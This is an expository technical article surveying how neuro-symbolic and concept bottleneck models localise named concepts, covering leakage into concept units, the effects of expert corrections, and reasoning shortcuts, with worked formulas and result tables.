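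Tigges and colleagues' tests measure how well a description predicts the behaviour of one neuron, not of the whole model. testingthewaters suggests that an explanation should help a researcher predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

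## How do neuro-symbolic models with named concept units arrange concepts?

The designer of a neuro-symbolic model can decide in advance which units carry a concept in at least one layer, whereas researchers studying an ordinary network have to find this out. The designer does this by creating *concept units*, each a unit or block of units with one named concept. Training then has to make each concept unit match its name, and depending on the design it may use a label for every concept, a logical rule or the structure of a question.

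A picture of a red cube beside a blue ball makes the designs easy to compare. The relevant concepts are "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball", and some questions about the picture also depend on which shape has which colour.

### One unit per concept

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a simple recipe for turning an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model. The designer resizes one layer so that it has as many units as there are concepts, and adds a loss that ties each unit to one of them. The part of the network up to that layer, $g$, turns an image $x$ into $k$ concept scores, and the part after it, $f$, turns the scores into an answer. Joint training minimises

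$$\sum_i \Bigl[\, L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\bigr) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_C\bigl(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\bigr) \Bigr],$$

where $y_i$ is the correct answer for image $i$ and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the image has concept $j$. The label for "red" appears only in the term for one unit, and this is all that makes it the "red" unit. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the names lose their hold and the model becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer.

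Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for grading arthritis in knee X-rays, with 10 concepts, and $\lambda = 0.01$ for identifying birds, with 112. Each bird concept's loss had a hundredth of the weight of the species loss, so all 112 together had slightly more weight than the species loss. Designers who want a stricter separation can train $g$ on the concept labels first and $f$ afterwards.

Training with concept labels adds concept information to the network as well as aligning it with the axes. On the birds, the joint model's units got 3.1% of concept labels wrong, while linear probes on a standard network got 9.3% wrong. If the standard network had held the same information in rotated form, the probes would have done equally well. The bottleneck raised the species error slightly, from 17.5% for the standard network to 19.9%, but did not increase error on the X-rays.

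One weakness of the bird labels is that the researchers gave every bird of a species the same labels to remove noise. If most crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labelled as having them. A unit for "black wings" can then score perfectly by recognising the species. The loss determines what value the unit should have, but not which part of the picture it should come from.

Only the resized layer is localised by design. The bird model's layers beneath it are a standard image network, Inception-v3, in which "red" can lie along any direction. Even the concept unit can carry extra information, because in joint training it passes on a real number instead of a yes or no. It might output 2 for one red object and 5 for another, and $f$ could use the difference. Leakage can arise this way. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that joint models with a single concept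 unit predicted the answer far better than the true concept label allows.

Four yes-or-no units for "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" also cannot fully describe the example scene of a red cube and a blue ball, because the same four would be active for a blue cube and a red ball. To show whether the picture contains a red cube, the designer has to add a unit for that combination or apply the bottleneck to each object separately. Adding a unit for every combination of four colours and four shapes would recreate the 16-unit code from Thorpe's example, in which no single unit stands for a colour.

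### A block of dimensions per concept

A bottleneck model also loses accuracy when its list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. Adding unlabelled units helps, but those units can encode any information. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) instead give each concept a block of $m$ dimensions.

An ordinary network first turns the image into a vector $h$. For each concept, two small layers turn $h$ into two vectors of length $m$: $c^+$, for when the concept is present, and $c^-$, for when it is absent. A scoring function reads both and estimates the probability $p$ that the concept is present. The block then holds the mixture

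$$c = p\,c^+ + (1 - p)\,c^-.$$

Suppose the two vectors for "red" are (2, 1) and (−1, 0), and $p$ is 0.9. The block for "red" is then (1.7, 0.9). With $k$ concepts, the whole layer has $k \cdot m$ dimensions, and a linear classifier usually predicts the answer from them.

The loss compares $p$ with the concept's label, as in a bottleneck model. All blocks share one scoring function, so "present" must lie along the same direction in every block. That direction takes up only one of the $2m$ dimensions of $c^+$ and $c^-$ combined, and the task loss can shape the rest. The concept is therefore localised to its block but can spread across the block's dimensions, like the distributed patterns that Hinton and colleagues confined to groups of units.

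Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, provide evidence that the spare capacity in concept embeddings matters. In a digit-addition task, they left concepts such as "the top digit is 6" out of the training labels. A bottleneck model and a concept embedding model both predicted the remaining concepts with an AUC of 0.99, but the bottleneck model found the right sum only 23% of the time, compared with 92% for the embedding model. The embeddings must have carried a lot of information about the digits beyond their named concepts.

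Hill and colleagues use this surplus to find narrower concepts. They collect a concept's block for every training image and split the blocks by whether the model predicts that the concept is present. They then train a sparse autoencoder on each group. Each learned feature becomes a new label, so the block for "contains vegetables" might yield the labels "contains onions" and "contains carrots".

The researchers then train a hierarchical model with both levels. For "red", it might compute separate vectors for "crimson" and "scarlet", weight each by its probability and add them to get the new $c^+$. The probability of "red" depends on the most likely kind of red and the most likely kind of not-red. If these are "crimson" at 0.9 and a kind of not-red at 0.2, the model averages 0.9 and 0.8 (1 − 0.2) to get 0.85. The narrower concepts have their own vectors only until the sum, which puts "crimson"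 and "scarlet" back into the same $m$ dimensions before they reach the classifier.

The new concepts reached an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.93 on five datasets. This average covers only the features that matched a concept on a prepared list, so it does not measure how many features are meaningful. A study with 20 participants on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, gives better evidence of this. Participants agreed that an image showed the narrower concept in 55% of cases, compared with 1% for random images, so many names still did not fit their images.

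### Units that a rule defines

Labelling every concept takes a lot of work, but *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić et al., 2018) can learn without these labels. It extends a probabilistic logic programming language with neural networks, whose outputs become the probabilities of logical statements. The digit-addition model described earlier trains on pairs of images labelled only with the sum of their digits.

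The logic program considers every combination of concept values $c$, each of which is a possible *world*, and adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which the answer $y$ follows from the rule. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, write this as

$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \models K\}\; p(c \mid x).$$

$K$ is the rule, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the combination satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network gives the first image probabilities of 0.7 for a 3, 0.2 for a 5 and 0.1 for an 8, and the second image 0.6 for a 5 and 0.4 for a 3. Six worlds have a non-zero probability.

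| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 8 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 13 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 11 |

The sum is 8 in two of these worlds, so its probability is 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50.

The same table shows how the rule trains the units. If the correct sum is 8, only those two worlds remain possible. The probability that the first digit is a 3 becomes 0.42/0.50 = 84%, while a 5 has probability 16% and an 8 is ruled out. Each digit has a score, which a softmax turns into a probability. The gradient of the log-probability of the correct sum with respect to that score is the digit's new probability minus its old one: +0.14 for "3", −0.04 for "5" and −0.10 for "8". Training therefore raises the score for "3" although nobody has labelled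 the image as a 3.

The rule takes the place of the concept labels because an output with the wrong meaning usually leads to wrong answers. However, some tasks allow a reasoning shortcut, in which the wrong meanings still give the right answers.

Listing all worlds quickly becomes impractical, since four images of digits allow 10,000. DeepProbLog therefore compiles the rule into a diagram of additions and multiplications that shares repeated steps. The diagram passes gradients back to the network's outputs. The logic program does not depend on the layers beneath those outputs, so they can have any architecture and any internal representation. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, report that most such systems train only on the final answer, although one they examined, DomiKnowS, also allows a separate loss for each concept.

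DeepProbLog avoids this problem by applying the same network to each image separately. In the example scene, a designer could likewise crop out the cube and the ball and obtain colour and shape probabilities for each. A rule could then require one object to be both red and a cube. "Red" would have the same position in both output vectors, but each vector would describe only one object, so its colour and shape would belong together.

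### Predicates over an object's vector

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) also treats objects separately, but uses degrees of truth instead of probabilities. Each object is a vector or a larger array of numbers. Each concept is a *predicate*, a function that takes the object's numbers and returns a value between 0 and 1. If the cube's vector is $v$, then $\text{Red}(v)$ might be 0.9 and $\text{Cube}(v)$ 0.8. "And" is usually computed by multiplication, so "red and a cube" is true to degree 0.72.

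These values behave differently from DeepProbLog's probabilities. If "red" has a degree of 0.9, "red and red" has a degree of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the degrees are multiplied even though both parts are the same statement. DeepProbLog would give 0.9, since both parts are true in the same worlds. The fuzzy version has the advantage of needing no sum over worlds, and it handles rules about all objects by averaging.

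For a rule about all objects, the system takes the rule's degree of truth for each one, $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and computes

$$1 - \Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i)^p\Bigr)^{1/p},$$

where a higher $p$ gives more weight to the worst violations. Take the rule that nothing is both red and blue. If the cube is red to degree 0.9 and blue to degree 0.2, it satisfies the rule to degree 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. If the ball satisfies it to degree 0.91, the rule as a whole is true to degree 0.86 with $p = 2$. Training adjusts the predicates to raise this number.

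However, the rule that nothing is both red and blue doesn't determine which predicate is "red". If the two colour predicates swapped meanings, the rule would be satisfied to exactly the same degree. A labelled fact, such as that a particular cube is red, distinguishes the two. Logic Tensor Networks accept facts and rules in the same language, so designers can combine them.

Only each predicate's output, a single named number, is localised. The predicate may be a neural network that uses every dimension of the object's vector. If the system also learns that vector, it could rotate the vector and adjust the predicates' input weights to match without changing any degree of truth. A designer can instead choose what each dimension means, for example by representing a colour as its amounts of red, green and blue. Even then, the concept "red" depends on all three numbers, since white contains as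 much red as pure red does.

### A space for each attribute

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that localises concepts less narrowly than a single unit but more narrowly than a whole vector. The model answers questions about pictures of simple objects, such as "What is the shape of the red object?" One network finds the objects, and another, ResNet-34, turns each into a vector. A third translates the question into a short program. For this question, the program selects the red object and then looks up its shape.

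Each attribute has an *operator*, a learned function that maps an object's vector into a space for that attribute alone. In the colour space, "red" and "blue" are learned vectors. The model compares the object with each by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them, and the probability that object $o$ is red is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\cos\bigl(\text{ColourOf}(o),\, v^{\text{red}}\bigr) - \gamma}{\tau}\right).$$

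Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are constants. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, a cosine of 0.9 gives a probability of 98%, and a cosine of 0.2 gives 5%.

"Red" has a direction in the colour space but no dimension of its own, because rotating the space along with all its colour vectors would leave every cosine the same. The design localises attributes by giving colour and shape separate spaces, although the underlying object vector can mix the two freely. "Beside" needs another space because a relation involves two objects. The model joins their vectors and compares the result with a vector for the relation.

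The training data has questions and answers but no concept labels. The program uses the colour operator for a question about colour, so training adjusts that operator when the answer is wrong. On new pictures, the model identified objects' properties with about 99% accuracy.

A further test shows that separate spaces do not guarantee separate concepts. In the training pictures, cubes were only grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were only red, green, purple or cyan. The test pictures swapped these colours. When Mao and colleagues trained the whole model on the training pictures, it learned to tell shapes apart by colour and did poorly on the test pictures. It reached 98.9% accuracy there only when they used operators trained beforehand and then frozen. The shape space had evidently encoded colour because colour was a reliable clue to the answer.

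With a shared colour space, adding a new colour takes only one more vector. The model first learned from pictures without purple objects. After fine-tuning on 100 pictures with them, it reached 93.9% accuracy, about five points higher than two models without such spaces. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) extends the arrangement to robot actions. Each concept has a learned part, such as a vector, and a small program that determines how it can combine with other concepts, as in "put the orange object left of the bottle".

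### Rules on top of a language model

All the designs so far shape the network during training. *ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from trained language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and attaches a sparse autoencoder to one layer. It uses labelled examples to find the features that represent each concept. A concept consists of a name, its features and a threshold. When the features' activation exceeds the threshold, the concept counts as true, and a logic engine applies rules written by the user. From "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA", for example, it can infer "Golden Gate Bridge" even if no feature represents that bridge.

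The study compared three ways to represent a concept, using 14 categories of unsafe text. A concept can be the one feature with the largest mean difference, a weighted sum of several such features, or a small decision tree that allows conditions such as "this feature but not that one". The scores are balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50%.

| Category | One feature | Five features | Decision tree |
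|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 91.1% | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| Hate speech | 74.8% | 79.7% | 70.7% |
| Terrorism | 52.2% | 72.4% | 86.0% |
| Misinformation | 51.2% | 51.1% | 62.0% |
| All 14 categories | 73.4% | 79.2% | 83.0% |

Sexual content is localised almost entirely in one feature of the autoencoder's dictionary, while terrorism needs a combination of features. The researchers interpret the poor result for misinformation as a sign that the dictionary has no feature close to that concept. A named concept can therefore correspond to one feature, several features, or almost nothing that the model represents.

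In another test, the system read descriptions of train carriages and identified the country whose flag matched their colours. When the descriptions used phrases such as "coloured like a tomato" instead of "red", the activations became weaker and spread over more features, and accuracy with Gemma fell from 93.7% to 86.0%.

On a test of logical deduction, the system raised Llama's accuracy from 51% to 95%. Much of this gain must come from the logic engine, which received the rules in formal notation, whereas the model alone had to extract them from the text. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the features represent the concepts. The engine also treats "red" and "cube" as separate true-or-false statements, so a rule that requires both would accept "a blue cube beside a red ball" unless it also tracked which word each activation came from.

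The named concepts exist only in the autoencoder's dictionary and the user's list. The design does not change the language model's layers before and after the autoencoder, so it does not localise any concepts within the model itself.

### What bottlenecks and dictionaries have in common

A bottleneck model learns its concepts from labels, and a sparse autoencoder finds features without any. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that both learn the same kind of object. Each has a list of directions $D_1, \dots, D_c$ in a layer, one per concept, and gives every input a non-negative amount of each. The vectors that such amounts can produce form a *concept cone*:

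$$\mathcal{C}_D = \Bigl\{\, \sum_{i=1}^{c} \alpha_i D_i \;:\; \alpha_i \ge 0 \,\Bigr\}.$$

In two dimensions, the cone generated by the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the upper-right quarter of the plane, which contains the direction (0.71, 0.71) but not (−1, 0).

Rocchi and colleagues reason that if an autoencoder has found the concepts people care about, its cone should contain the bottleneck's directions. They measure this as *coverage*, the share of those directions' squared length that sparse, non-negative combinations of the autoencoder's directions can reproduce. They also measure $R^2$, how well a linear model predicts the bottleneck's concept scores from the autoencoder's features. As a control, they repeat both measurements with an untrained autoencoder.

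| Network and images | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained | $R^2$, trained | $R^2$, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

The untrained autoencoder has the highest coverage in every comparison. Rocchi and colleagues attribute this to its lack of structure. A lack of structure helps because their dictionaries have twice as many directions as the layer has dimensions. When that many directions are random, there is an even chance that their cone fills the entire space and so contains every possible concept.

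A second problem with coverage is that a bottleneck's directions read a concept from the layer, while an autoencoder's directions rebuild the layer from its features. Suppose a layer holds one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0.71, 0.71). The weights that read the first concept without interference from the second are (1, −1), which lie outside the cone of the two concept directions. A perfect unit for the first concept would therefore have a coverage of 0.5, even though the dictionary is correct. This could partly explain the low scores of trained autoencoders.

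The $R^2$ results are better evidence of a connection. On ImageNet, training more than doubles the score, so the features capture much of what the bottleneck's concepts express. On the bird images, an untrained dictionary already reaches 0.85, and training adds only 0.11. Even when $R^2$ is high, a bottleneck concept usually corresponds to a mixture of features rather than a single one. When the researchers matched features to concepts one by one and compared the most active ones on each image, the F1 score was at most 0.17 for the trained autoencoders in these comparisons.

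Bottlenecks and autoencoders still differ in what determines their directions. Labels tie each of a bottleneck's directions to a name, and the model can discard anything that neither the labels nor the task requires. An autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole layer, including properties nobody labelled. Many different dictionaries do this about equally well, so small changes in dictionary size, sparsity or training can produce very different features. A bottleneck's units are also part of the model, which needs them to produce an answer, whereas a network runs as before when its autoencoder is removed.

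## Does a concept unit hold its own concept and nothing else?

Training determines what a concept unit holds, whatever name its designer gives it. If a unit named "red" also holds other information, this is called leakage. If it holds something else entirely and the model still gives correct answers, the model has learned a reasoning shortcut. Leakage occurs even in models trained with a label for every concept. Reasoning shortcuts are mainly a problem for models that learn their concepts from a rule and the final answers.

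### How one unit can hold five concepts

A unit that outputs a number between 0 and 1 can encode more than whether its concept is present. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built an extreme example with five concepts. Each unit had a value between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present, and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. They divided both ranges into 16 equal parts, one for each combination of the other four concepts, and placed the unit's value in the matching part. Rounding the units to 0 or 1 gives the right value for every concept, but all five concepts can also be recovered from any single unit read to four decimal places.

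They compared this code with a clean one, whose values were random within the same two ranges. Standard measures of disentanglement hardly distinguished the two. The DCI measure fell only from 99.99% for the clean code to 99.50% for the leaky one. But the oracle impurity score rose from 4.7% to 22.6%, so it does respond to leakage.

Training can make a concept unit encode information about other concepts whenever that information helps with the task. Suppose the answer is "yes" if a picture contains something red or something square. The "red" unit might output 0.1 when neither is present, 0.4 when there is only something square, and 0.9 when there is something red. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit always classifies "red" correctly. But any value above 0.25 also means the answer is "yes", so the rest of the model doesn't need the "square" unit.

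A concept unit that also holds other information causes a problem when somebody corrects its value. For a blue square, the "red" unit outputs 0.4 and the model correctly answers "yes". If an expert sets the unit to its true value of 0, the answer changes to "no", which is wrong.

### Corrections that make the answer worse

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage about the answer as

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

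where $I$ is mutual information, $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $y$, $\hat{c}_i$ is the unit's output and $c_i$ is the true concept. If "red" and "square" are independent and each is present half the time, the true value of "red" removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. The leaky unit removes all of it, so its score is 0.62. A companion score applies the same subtraction to pairs of units, to detect information about other concepts.

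They also measured the harm directly by replacing every predicted concept in a trained model with its true value and comparing the resulting accuracy with that of a classifier trained on true concepts from the start. The table shows three pairs of models. TabularToy consists of made-up numbers, and the other datasets of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. The concept weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels count in training.

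| Dataset | The two models | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Points lost after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities; unbounded scores | 99.3%; 99.5% | 99.0%; 99.1% | 0; 30 |
| dSprites | Concept weight 5; 0.5 | 99.3%; 99.2% | 96.5%; 96.5% | 0; 14 |
| 3dshapes | Concept weight 0.1; 0.01 | 100%; 100% | 100%; 100% | 0; 67 |

These losses can occur even when concept accuracy is high. In the last pair, both models had nearly every concept right, so the corrections did little more than remove the decimals from the concept values, yet one model lost two thirds of its accuracy. A large loss is therefore strong evidence of leakage in a bottleneck model, but a small loss does not rule it out, because the classifier may have had little use for the extra information.

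Concept units can also leak information about things outside the list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on pictures in which each class had its own background colour 75% of the time. The model recognised the concepts in ordinary pictures as well as a model trained without the colours, but it often misclassified them. Its impurity scores were also higher, which suggests that the concept units had passed on the background colour.

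### Why units leak

Parisini and colleagues varied the training conditions to find out what causes leakage. One cause was a low concept weight, which makes training favour better answers over cleaner concepts. Raising the weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and with weights above about 10 the models often failed to learn the task properly.

The type of unit matters as well. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, and raising the concept weight helped them less.

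Leakage can also occur when the listed concepts are not enough to determine the answer. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the model finds signs of spread in the image, it may learn to encode them in the unit for tumour grade. When the researchers removed a large share of the concepts from their datasets, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons.

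A classifier that is too simple also increases leakage. A linear layer cannot compute whether exactly one of two concepts is present, so the concept units have to do part of that calculation. Leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons when the task was non-linear and the classifier was linear.

Hard units, which pass on only a 0 or a 1, avoid the problem when trained separately from the classifier, but the model is less accurate. In Galliamov and colleagues' tests on bird pictures, such a model identified species with 64.4% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for a model with soft units trained jointly with the classifier.

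### Leakage in concept embeddings

Concept embedding models give each concept a block of dimensions, so they have far more room for extra information. Across the embedding models that Parisini and colleagues trained, task accuracy rose with the amount of information the blocks carried about the answer, but showed no such relation to concept accuracy. Earlier experiments on the bird pictures had suggested the same, since removing up to 90% of the concepts left task accuracy almost unchanged.

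Putting more weight on the concept labels did not reduce leakage. Each concept's probability carried less information about other concepts, but its block carried more. Because the classifier takes the blocks as input, checking only the probabilities would give the false impression that leakage had fallen.

Corrections are also a less reliable test for these models. Each block mixes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", both of which depend on the picture, and a correction selects one of them outright. If training includes random corrections, the model can learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector a truthful correction will select. Parisini and colleagues call this *alignment leakage* and found it on two of five datasets. Leakage can therefore make an embedding model improve after corrections.

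### Limiting what the units can carry

Galliamov and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the architecture alone. Let $X$ be the picture, $Z$ the features beneath the concept units, $C$ the units and $Y$ the answer. Training maximises

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C).$$

The last term, an *information bottleneck*, penalises all the information the units carry about the picture, while the other terms reward information useful for the concepts and the answer. The table gives results on the bird pictures for the version that estimates $I(X;C)$ directly, with impurity on a scale from 0 to 100.

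| Model | Oracle impurity, before and after | Species accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard units, separate training | 3.8; 3.7 | 64.4%; 69.1% |
| Hard units, joint training | 4.3; 2.6 | 65.0%; 65.5% |
| Units that output a distribution (ProbCBM) | 4.3; 2.6 | 71.8%; 73.4% |
| Concepts predicted in sequence (AR-CBM) | 3.9; 2.7 | 76.1%; 77.4% |
| Embeddings trained with corrections (IntCEM) | 8.7; 6.1 | 75.9%; 77.3% |

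The table leaves out the jointly trained model with soft units. Its "before" scores match, to the last digit, those that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published for their clean synthetic code, which suggests a copying error.

The other impurity scores are also hard to interpret, because the model in the top row scores 3.8 even though it should have no leakage. Most of the fall from 4.3 to 2.6 is below 3.8, and that part may not reflect less leakage. The fall for the embedding model is more convincing because its scores stay above 3.8.

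Corrections provide a test that does not depend on this score. On AwA2, a set of animal pictures, corrections lowered a soft bottleneck model's accuracy from 87.6% to an average of 84.8% over different numbers of corrected concept groups. With the penalty, corrections raised accuracy from 87.4% to an average of 92.2%. The bird results are harder to interpret, because the average with the penalty was 64.6%, below the 72.6% without corrections. This does not fit the steady rise that the researchers describe.

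It is also unclear why the penalty works. Galliamov and colleagues found that ordinary bottleneck units carried less information about the picture than the penalised ones, even though the penalty is meant to reduce this information. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful information along with the rest. If so, the benefit may come from the terms that reward useful information.

### Looking at the wrong part of the picture

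A unit can predict its concept accurately from evidence unrelated to that concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the unit for a bird's tail colour depends on the tail. "Locality" here refers to regions of the image, not hidden dimensions, so a concept can have a unit to itself and still fail this test.

The first experiment used pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent, so a shape on the left gave no clue to the one on the right. All the models learned every concept perfectly. The researchers then searched for the changes outside a shape's region that most altered the model's prediction for that shape. On average, these changes moved the prediction by at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in models with seven layers. Depth mattered more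 than the number of weights or the size of the image area that fed into each unit.

Such changes may produce pictures unlike any in the training data, so the result shows sensitivity to unusual pictures more than reliance on the wrong evidence. A gentler test compared real pictures that share one concept but differ in others. When training included half of the possible combinations of concepts, the largest change was only 0.06 for simple shapes and 0.14 for photographs. Varied training data therefore solves much of the problem for normal inputs.

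In a further test, the researchers blacked out either a concept's own region or another concept's region. A good unit should respond strongly to the first change and hardly at all to the second. The figures are average changes in the prediction.

| Pictures and model | Own region covered | Another region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes, bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Simple shapes, embeddings | 0.380 | 0.355 |
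| Birds, bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes, bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |

In the bird images, covering the tail barely affected the model's prediction of tail colour, because it could predict the colour from the head and body. The labels encourage this because they are the same for every bird of a species.

Raman and colleagues think embedding models may be an improvement because they were less sensitive in the search for harmful changes (0.72, against 1.00 for the bottleneck). The masking results for the simple shapes suggest the opposite, because the bottleneck unit responded about ten times as strongly to its own region as to another, while the embedding model responded almost equally to both.

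A bound in the same paper shows how easily correlations can replace a concept. Suppose $s$ clues from other concepts each occur with probability at least $\beta$ and are right at least $1 - \alpha$ of the time. Some predictor that uses only those concepts then has an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1 - \beta)^s.$$

With ten clues that each occur 30% of the time and are right 95% of the time when they do, the error is at most 8%. The formula treats the clues as independent, and its second term is the chance that none of them occurs. The bird pictures have 112 concepts, so there are plenty of clues.

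### Right answers, wrong names

If a model learns without concept labels, a unit's name may not match its content at all. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with pictures of two bits. Each picture's label is the XOR of its bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The model has one unit for each bit and a fixed rule that computes XOR from the units. Training uses only the pictures and their XOR labels.

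Suppose the network can map each pair of bits to any pair of unit values. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give label 0, so either can replace the other, as can (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both give label 1. Each of the four inputs therefore has two acceptable outputs, so $2^4 = 16$ maps give the correct label for every input. Here are four of them.

| True bits | Correct map | Both flipped | Swapped | Collapsed |
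|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

In the collapsed map, the first unit is always 0 and the second contains the label. Neither original bit can be recovered from the units.

If each unit receives only its own bit, it can copy the bit, flip it or output a constant. A constant fails because XOR depends on both bits. Copying one bit and flipping the other gets every label wrong. Only two maps remain, the correct one and the one with both bits flipped.

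The flipped solution is perfectly localised. The first unit determines the first bit completely and contains no information about the second. If the bits are independent and balanced, a probe restricted to one unit reaches 100% accuracy, the DCI completeness score is 1, and the oracle impurity and both leakage scores are ideally 0. But anyone who reads the unit's output as the value of the bit will be wrong every time.

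These measures miss the error because they test only whether a unit predicts the concept. A probe learns the direction of the relationship from labelled examples, so it can predict the concept equally well from a unit that is always wrong and one that is always right. Finding the error requires comparing the value the unit gives for the concept with the true value.

High confidence doesn't show that a unit has learned the correct concept either. The labels fit the correct map and the flipped one equally well, so a well-calibrated model would give each bit a probability of 50%. But DeepProbLog treats the units as independent, and two independent units at 50% produce the correct XOR only half the time. Training therefore pushes the model towards complete confidence in one of the two maps.

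The consequences appear when somebody reuses the concepts in a different task. If a car must stop for both red lights and pedestrians, a model that labels pedestrians as red lights will always stop correctly. Marconato and colleagues imagine transferring these concepts to an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, the ambulance would drive on even if a pedestrian was in the road.

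### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this kind of counting into a general result. Let $\alpha$ be a map from the true concepts $g$ to the learned ones, and let $\beta_K$ be the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The number of maps that fit the training data perfectly is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\Bigl\{\beta_K(\alpha(g)) = \beta_K(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\Bigr\}.$$

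One of these is the correct map, and all the others are shortcuts. If the network can learn any map and the data include every combination of concepts, the sum becomes

$$\prod_{y} n_y^{\,n_y},$$

where $n_y$ is the number of combinations that lead to answer $y$. For two bits this gives $2^2 \times 2^2 = 16$, and for the XOR of three bits it gives $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$. Adding two digits allows about $5 \times 10^{78}$ maps. For a driving task with 21 concepts and four possible actions, the researchers' formula gives roughly $10^{903}$.

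The training data identify the concepts only if exactly one way of assigning concepts to the pictures gives the right answers. For a completely flexible network, this requires each answer to correspond to a single combination of concepts, which is rarely true of useful rules. The result assumes that the picture determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. It holds even with unlimited data, so more examples of the same kind cannot remove a shortcut. Removing one requires changing the rule, the range of combinations in the data, the training objective or the network's structure.

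For two bits, one can work out what each change achieves.

| Change | Maps left if the network is free | Maps left if each unit sees only its own bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 |
| The units must allow reconstruction of the picture | 4 | 2 |
| Concept labels for the pair (0, 1) | 8 | 1 |
| A second task, the AND of the bits | 4 | 1 |

Reconstruction rules out the collapsed map because different pictures must produce different unit values. The four remaining maps each give every bit its own unit, but three of them are wrongly named. In this example, reconstruction therefore ensures localisation but not correct names. Once each unit receives only its own bit, a single labelled pair is enough to rule out the flipped solution.

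Using the same network for every bit does not rule out wrong concepts when there are two bits, because the network can flip both without changing the label. It does rule out this flip with three bits, because three zeros must give label 0 and flipping them all would give 1. For digit addition, sharing the network reduces the number of possible concept assignments from astronomical to one. Two copies of the same digit $c$ must add up to $2c$, so the network has to assign the value $c$ to each.

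### How well the remedies work

The 2023 study tested these predictions on DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the semantic loss, which penalises a network during training when its concepts are improbable under the rule. For each method and task, the researchers trained models until 30 gave nearly perfect answers, then checked their concepts.

When the data included all combinations and one network processed the whole input, every model for the XOR of three bits had a shortcut, as did 83% to 100% of those for digit addition. When the models processed each bit or digit separately, which is called *disentanglement*, the share with shortcuts fell to zero for every method on both tasks, as the theory predicts.

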